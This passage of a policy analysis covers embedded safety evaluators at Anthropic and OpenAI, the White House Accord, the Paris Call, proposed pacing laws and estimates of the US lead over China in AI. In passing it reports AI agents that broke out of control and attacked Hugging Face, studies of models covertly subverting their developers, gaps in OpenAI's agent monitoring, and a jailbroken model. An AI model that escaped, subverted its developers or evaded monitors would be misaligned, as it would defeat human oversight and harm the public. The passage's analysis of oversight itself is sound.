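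METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can only require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thought the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

Anthropic gives these terms to METR alone. The company has three tiers of access, and the lowest includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The review of chemical and biological weapons therefore currently has the weakest publication rights. A detailed account of what a model can do with a virus might help an attacker,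 which is a decent reason for caution, but a company could give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing finding. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after the review.

The terms improved during negotiations. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

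All of this depends on Anthropic's consent. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that they are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares the evaluators instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but evaluators may still hope for a job at Anthropic later.

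Karpf is probably right that a voluntary inspector will be weakest when a company has the most to hide. But his objection is more about how long the benefit lasts than whether it exists. If METR published a damaging report in March and Anthropic ended the arrangement in April, the public would still have the report and would also know that Anthropic had ended the arrangement.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

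Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published seven principles for such work. One of them gives OpenAI time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

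| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of an internal risk team | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, data and approved staff, for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
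| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Redactions; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

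Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, has the most carefully specified task. Its team of six will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out attempts at subversion, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Because the task is written as a set of claims, readers can see whether the assessment confirms each one, refutes it or leaves it open.

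The rules on conversations are tighter. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. It may not publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about a model, and Apollo had no documents to prove it, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the lapse before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

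In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It can take disputes as far as the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

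The ban on publishing about internal models is a serious limit, because the agents that broke out in July included models that OpenAI had not released. For such models, the committee will have to act on Transluce's findings without public pressure.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily, but he concludes that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. His most important complaint is that none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the task Amodei listed first when he proposed embedded evaluators. Without that check, evaluators can provide useful information about a model but very little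 about whether the company would keep a promise to slow down.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, similarly says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation should not be able to set different terms for each investigator. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's project is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October.

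A public dispute between Apollo and OpenAI in early December showed how much the scope of an evaluation matters. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the evaluation as covering only "part of the training of one model". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators have the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers), with its transcripts and monitors, and can ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

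Such a report would be of some use, because legislators would learn from it that voluntary access was too narrow to settle the question. It would be much less useful than an answer, and a narrow study could do harm if the public took the evaluator's presence as proof that the company was safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

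There is already some evidence that outsiders find problems insiders miss. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in the summer of 2026, while the company was extending the system's coverage, and that OpenAI said their findings helped it strengthen the safeguards. That benefit would remain even if talks between the United States and China ended.

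### Antitrust law and agreements on pace

An evaluator needs the consent of only one company, but a common pace requires an agreement between competitors, which may violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have long treated agreements among rivals to limit output as one of the clearest violations. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to train no larger model for six months, a customer or a prosecutor could argue that they had illegally agreed to limit output.

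A good motive would not necessarily protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and held that anyone who thought competition too dangerous in some industry should take that argument to Congress.

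Under antitrust law, a company may slow down alone, because doing so involves no agreement with a competitor. Companies may also jointly lobby for a law that would restrain them all. They can compare safety methods and develop standards with much less legal risk than agreeing on pace, as long as they do not use the meetings to fix prices or release dates. The antitrust waiver that Sinha describes would permit direct agreements on pace, and legislation that imposed the same limit on every developer would make such agreements unnecessary. So far, companies have kept to steps they can take alone and to joint commitments about safeguards, roughly as one would expect under existing law.

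### The White House Accord

The broadest of these joint commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document dated 29 September 2026 and subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and Trump ordered the executive branch to use it the same day.

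IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes much of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model itself;
2. an internal team with the authority to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
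3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord leaves open whether governments should later turn the steps into law.

On paper, the accord extends outside evaluation from two companies to every leading American developer. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, although their heads opposed a self-regulatory body in August. But that body would presumably have had some power over its members, while the accord gives nobody power over its signatories. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff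 Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator, decide what to show it, and declare the third layer complete. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already linked its four agreements to the accord. If OpenAI's narrow terms satisfy the accord, Meta or xAI could satisfy it with even narrower ones. The accord has probably made it more embarrassing to have no outside evaluator, but it has done little to settle what an evaluator must be able to see.

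Courts may do more to force disclosure, because a plaintiff in an American lawsuit can demand internal documents, which no evaluator at OpenAI can do. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the July break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and can take years.

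### Testing before release, and the Paris Call

The US government has meanwhile taken on a role that the accord does not mention. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any intention to require licences. The government has gone further in practice, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

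These episodes weaken the claim that America cannot hold back because China will not. An administration that rejects a pause kept two leading American models off the market for 19 days, without any Chinese restraint in return. This shows that the government can act quickly against a particular model when it wants to. But the government did not stop Anthropic from training new models, so the episode is not evidence that Washington would accept slower development of frontier models.

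Early access could have considerable value on its own. A government that learns in advance that a model is good at breaking into computers can warn the operators of hospitals and power grids before the model is released or stolen. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is hard to judge how much of this the framework achieves. Secrecy may be necessary for the details of a weapon test, but it also makes it difficult to tell a safety decision from a political favour, which adds a risk of misuse to the cost of the framework (c).

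The broadest agreement among democracies is weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

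The promise to send alerts is more clearly useful on its own than the promise of outside testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to another company, and the next victim may be in another country. If a Canadian company learns within hours how a group of escaped agents is getting into servers, it can close the hole whether or not anyone has told the Chinese government. But a signatory can put off building the alert system indefinitely, and the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when outside testing applies.

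The American and French texts cover different groups of companies. Google and Meta accepted external evaluators in Washington but did not sign in Paris, Microsoft signed only in Paris, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. The US government is absent from the French text, the only one that involves other governments. Democratic coordination in Amodei's sense, with common standards and a limit on unchecked progress, therefore does not yet exist, and China has had little to do with the failure to build it so far.

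### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei tried to fill part of this gap at the end of November with an early outline of American legislation. It has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details and criticises them on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown.

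A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. This would answer Karpf's main objection, because a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators. Lifland supports all three requirements.

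In a separate post on the essay, Mowshowitz doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law and keeps another for its real decisions. He thinks embedded evaluators would partly solve this, because someone inside the company can compare the document with what people do.

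Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, or its internal training and use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to keep them from making these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. The events of June are a reason to require such a procedure if the government is given this power. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

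The speed limit is a fixed waiting period after a company builds a new model, during which the company may not use that model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. The company could still do research with its older models, and the rule would not in itself stop it from selling the new one. Evaluators could use the waiting period to look for faults in the new model before it began to influence its successors.

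A waiting period is more workable than a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would require deciding task by task what help from AI is acceptable. Under a waiting period, an inspector has to establish when the model was finished, whether it is significantly more capable than the last one, and whether anyone has used it for research too early. Whether the model is significantly more capable is open to dispute, but evaluators with access to internal systems are well placed to determine whether it was used too early.

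To pace AI development more generally, Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to measure, whereas thresholds bring back the disputes about what counts as safe enough.

Amodei wants such a law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Under that arrangement, California could continue to sue OpenAI.

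Congress has not passed anything of the kind, but Anthropic has taken two voluntary steps. It will observe a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data.) Lifland estimates from modelling that the waiting period would delay dangerous capabilities by weeks if Anthropic kept it up, and that postponing the run would delay them by days.

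The direct safety benefit is therefore small. Lifland values the waiting period partly as practice, which seems the better reason for it. Anthropic will find out which teams depend on the newest model, how staff might get around the rule, and what it loses by waiting. A legislator choosing between 60 and 90 days currently has almost no experience to draw on.

### Preparing to verify

Several of the 23 recommendations in IFP's report concern tools that governments would need before they could agree on any pace. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would set up hardware on which government, companies and nonprofits could test their methods, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate building a data centre whose operations outsiders could fully verify.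 Two American research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes. IFP also asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

One recommendation is for American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without other countries' cooperation. American officials could use this monitoring to learn how fast China was building compute, and so how cautious the United States could be, even if China never signed an agreement.

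Two other early steps would prepare for talks. In one, the United States would use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures. In the other, countries with national AI institutes would work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on their own technical capacity. The joint guidelines require China to take part, even if they fall far short of a treaty, so they would have little value on their own if China walked away. The work among countries with institutes would keep most of its value, because British and American officials would still have to decide when automated research inside their own companies had become too dangerous.

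IFP's version of pacing is also conditional. Governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and compute to safety research, to defences, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Until then it could proceed at full speed, and IFP expects that even with pacing, the frontier might advance much faster than it does today. This may reassure someone who fears losing to China, but if governments set the thresholds too high, the pacing would never take effect.

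These are still only proposals. If two governments decided in 2028 that they wanted an agreement, it would be too late to make up for two years of missing research.

### Which steps use up the lead

Most of what companies and governments have done or proposed so far doesn't require anyone to give up a lead, because developers can keep training their next models. These measures include embedded evaluators, the accord's audits and board committees, the incident alerts promised in Paris, risk assessments, verification research and shared guidelines. The same is true of testing before release, as long as training continues during the tests.

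Such measures could still shrink the lead if they helped secrets leak. An evaluator who knew how a model was built could pass that knowledge to a competitor, and a Chinese intelligence service might try to recruit an evaluator. Anthropic's rule on architecture and OpenAI's insistence that Apollo use company machines reduce this danger, but they also somewhat limit what the evaluators can learn. Opponents who worry about China therefore have much more reason to care how companies secure these arrangements than to oppose them.

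Waiting periods, delayed training runs, caps on research compute and thresholds that block training do slow development, so the objection about the lead is a serious one here. But Anthropic's two experiments reduce the American lead very little, because that lead depends on the country's best models, whichever company makes them. When Anthropic waits for 14 days and OpenAI does not, Anthropic risks falling behind OpenAI, while the best American models improve at nearly the same rate. The safety benefit is also limited, because OpenAI's next model arrives no later. A law that bound every American developer would treat companies equally and protect the public much better, but it would slow the whole country, and the size of its lead over China would then matter.

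## How long the leading countries can slow down before a rival catches up

A slowdown that binds every American developer uses up part of the American lead. If the best American models reach some level of ability seven months before the best Chinese ones, and a new rule makes the Americans three months later than they would have been, the lead falls to four months. Whatever delays the Chinese developers adds months back. The accounting is therefore:

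lead after pacing = present lead − delay accepted + delay imposed on the rival

All three quantities have to refer to the same level of capability, because one rule may delay an early milestone by two months and a later one by five. The delay may also differ from the period written into the rule. The last quantity includes the effects of deliberate government action, mainly restrictions on chip exports, and the automatic effect of Chinese developers having fewer new American models to copy.

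### Measuring the lead

Researchers usually measure how far behind a model is by working out how long ago the leading models reached its score on a set of tests. Many compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, because most Chinese companies have published their best models as open weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

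Others find longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests.

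Estimates of the lag vary partly because they rest on different kinds of test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes two kinds of hacking test that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on open-weight models in July. On 70 separate tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did as well in June as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had done in February, a lag of four months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the lag was around seven months. AISI gives the simulation less weight because it covers fewer scenarios and doesn't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. But keeping to a long plan is a large part of what matters to anyone worried about swarms of autonomous agents.

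The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong comparing 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If that explains the difference, public leaderboards make the lead look shorter than it is.

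The measured lag also depends on the date. It can change by weeks when either side releases a model, so Raschka's 93 days and Epoch AI's average can both be right. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measures the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, by this measure, open-weight models trail by 4.4 months and their task length doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months even if American developers did not slow down. The rates may well not hold, because a follower that gains ground by copying has less left to copy as it gets closer. Mozilla also has an interest in the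 result, since it campaigns for open models.

### What a benchmark gap leaves out

Public tests cover only models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which raises it from an average of seven months to nine. But some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, so a comparison that uses only open-weight models may miss the strongest Chinese ones and overstate the American lead.

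A test score also measures only what one copy of a model can do, not how many copies its owner can run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it lists at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points lower than the best overall on the index Mozilla used. A government that wanted millions of agents for research or hacking would need a great deal of compute, and the United States has a much larger lead in compute than in test scores.

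The size of the US lead over China in AI compute depends on what one counts. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* puts the US share of the world's AI compute at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%, which makes the US lead over China five to one. ChinaTalk compares the countries' top laboratories, including compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, and gets a ratio of about sixteen to one.

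IFP estimates that, on past trends, the larger ratio, sixteen to one, should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so the lead depends on the number of doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, so each adds a little over three months. By the same rule, a ratio of five to one gives a lead of about seven and a half months, and American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose roughly three months of a 13-month lead. Astral Codex Ten equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or between three and a half and seven months per doubling. The conversion is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two, even assuming that past trends continue, which they may not once AI models do most of the research.

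A gap in months also doesn't measure whether the trailing model is already dangerous. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Someone could use that model against a hospital no matter how much better the newest American model was.

### What a waiting period would use up

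Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay from several kinds of pacing. The two most relevant milestones are the full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei proposes, would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively.

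White-collar automation is probably delayed further because each generation of AI has to finish its waiting period before it can help build the next, so the waits add up. Postponing a single pretraining run doesn't have this effect. In Lifland's model, if a company postpones a run by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 to 3 days later, although he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

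The estimates depend on generous assumptions. Lifland supposes that the 60–90-day rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A law on Amodei's terms would presumably cause less delay and use up less of the lead. The 14-day figures assume that developers observe the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Every number is also the median of a wide distribution of simulated delays. The range of 3.5 to 5 months seems to come from the difference between 60 and 90 days, so it doesn't cover the full uncertainty.

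The table applies the accounting to white-collar automation, on the harsh assumption that nothing delays China. The starting leads are three months (Raschka), six and a half months (80,000 Hours), and nine months (ChinaTalk, counting unreleased models). A negative number means China arrives first.

| Present lead | After a 14-day waiting period | After a 60–90-day waiting period | After a one-year slowdown |
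|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | −0.5 to −2 months | −9 months |
| 6.5 months | 5.5 months | 3 to 1.5 months | −5.5 months |
| 9 months | 8 months | 5.5 to 4 months | −3 months |

The United States could apply the 14-day rule that Anthropic is trying out to the whole country and stay ahead on any of these figures. With the longer rule, it would stay ahead on the two larger estimates of its lead but lose first place on the smallest. The smallest estimate compares only released models, so an opponent who relies on it should explain why American companies' unreleased models do not count. But if the real delay were twice Lifland's median, it would use up the middle lead. Legislators could deal with some of this uncertainty by starting with a short period and measuring its effects before lengthening it.

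All three leads are too short for a one-year slowdown. Without China's agreement, the extra months have to come from the last term of the equation.

### Adding months to the lead

The lead would be a poor thing to rely on if China had some unused advantage that could suddenly speed it up. Qian goes through the usual candidates and finds little in them:

- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
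- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Raw text is also becoming less important, since pretraining's share of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026.

This leaves chips as the main constraint, so proposals to widen the lead concentrate on them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By one analysis it cites, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines and can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory. More compute also lets laboratories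 run more experiments and so develop better methods. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its figures. But the paper also cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who call the chip shortage a chief constraint, and they have no obvious reason to help Anthropic's case.

Copying is the other large factor. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow American work. IFP attributes about six and a half months of this to distillation alone. The rest comes from things like buying older training data at a fraction of the price, reading about techniques that American laboratories have already tried, and theft. American companies have started to improve their defences. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new safeguards, which include hiding its models' full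 reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers still offer access to Claude in China through foreign proxies. Hiding the reasoning also helps least in programming, because the files the model edits and the tests it runs must remain visible on the customer's own computer. Programming is the most important skill for automating AI research, and the one in which Chinese models are closest to American ones.

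If the United States achieved a lead of 13 or 14 months, a year's slowdown would leave it one or two months ahead. A two-year slowdown would use up the entire lead even at the top of Anthropic's range. The lead would also take time to grow, because Chinese developers would keep the chips and knowledge they already have.

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated research to shrink the American lead substantially but not eliminate it, partly because a slower American frontier gives Chinese developers less to copy. If better security had already stopped the copying, however, an American slowdown would not hold Chinese developers back any further, and each month of delay would shorten the lead by a full month.

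### How much time safety needs

In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because current models misbehave in instructive ways. He compares alignment work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and he expects researchers to learn far more from a year of work on today's models.

In his November essay, Amodei goes further, writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland notes that the essay relies little on international coordination and takes Amodei to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so. Lifland disagrees because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He thinks researchers are not within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align an AI much more capable than people, even accounting for AI companies'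 plans to use AI to speed up safety research. No estimate of the American lead is close to that long, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about the goal. Cutting a risk from 20% to 8% is a large reduction, but 8% is still not very small, so Lifland could accept Amodei's September claim and reject the November one. They also disagree about how hard alignment is, and neither has strong evidence for how many years it will take. Amodei gives good reasons to think that research on current models is productive, but productive research may still take a decade. Lifland's "many years" is also an expert's opinion, whereas his delay estimates at least come from a model whose assumptions others can change. Amodei's year or two is longer than the lead on any current measurement, which favours Lifland on this point. Even Amodei's plan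 works without China only if export controls and security lengthen the US lead.

Slowing down could still be worthwhile even if, as Lifland concludes, the whole lead cannot provide enough time. Opponents of the early stages might argue otherwise, but they would be assuming that safety arrives all at once on a known date. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to need any amount of extra time up to ten years. Six extra months would then have a 5% chance of being enough. Those odds are poor, and Lifland would be right to keep asking for a treaty, but reducing catastrophic risk by five percentage points would still justify considerable sacrifice. Someone certain that alignment needs at least five years would value the six months much less, but the time would still let engineers repair particular faults, such as a test environment that agents can escape from.

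Lifland himself doesn't draw the opponents' conclusion. He calls a 60–90-day waiting period helpful but wants a longer one, and he wants American companies to go as slowly as they safely can even if talks with Beijing fail.

The two men also differ on when to use the lead. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei rejects a pause and wants to slow down as models approach critical capability. A country can use each month of its lead only once, so it should ideally slow down when researchers can learn the most from the extra time. Waiting for that moment is risky, though, if progress is accelerating and nobody can recognise the moment in advance.

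### What losing the lead would mean

The negative numbers in the table are alarming only if China arriving first would be very harmful. David Sacks has treated that harm as almost self-evident, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Anthropic's policy paper makes the fullest case for this view by describing two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls, and democracies have a large lead and set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese companies have reached or nearly reached the frontier, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

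Anthropic's most distinctive argument is that powerful AI might do much of the work of repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, and those people can refuse. Anthropic also expects that a state could put a new hacking or drone-control capability to military use within weeks of a model acquiring it, and it doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful as American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

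Anthropic worries that a close race would do harm even before China took the lead, because companies would skip safety tests and governments would become reluctant to regulate. If so, a fall in the US lead from six and a half months to three would be harmful even though the United States was still ahead, and decisions about any waiting period should account for that harm. The harm would also grow gradually as the lead shrank. Anthropic warns that the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's belief that whoever wins AI simply wins.

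In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Different countries may lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics and factory use. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as software. Bauschard would ask of any claimed lead whether the technology works outside a test, whether the other side has countermeasures, whether its owner can deploy it widely, and whether the lead will survive the next release. An American model might be the best in September and a Chinese one in October without either army becoming stronger.

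An example from Anthropic shows how a lead of a few months can have practical value. In April it gave selected partners access to its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those bugs to get further into American infrastructure. The example also partly supports Bauschard, because the lead's value came from a particular capability and would have been lost if nobody had fixed the bugs. A slowdown that briefly put China ahead would do the most damage if a capability of this kind appeared during those months.

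Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself, because he says AI may escape human control when he writes about safety but assumes it will obey the Chinese state when he writes about China. This is less of a contradiction than it appears. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks and that, if they avoided them, they could dominate democracies militarily. Either outcome would be bad, and his argument doesn't require both. The objection is stronger when applied to the United States. An American company that builds a model first but can't control it has not protected anyone from China, so the value of the lead depends partly on the safety work that pacing is supposed to make possible.

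A very large lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. The way politicians describe the stakes may matter too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a bigger prize for the winner leaves less room for an agreement that both players would rationally accept. Bessent described the largest possible prize when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China led.

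## How a rival may respond, and commitments that lapse if it refuses

A government that slows its own companies has to guess whether its rival will slow down too, carry on, or speed up to exploit the opening. Game theory assumes that each side does what serves it best, given what it expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the KU Leuven model, in which two states seek superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant work. In this model, a bigger prize leaves less room for agreement.

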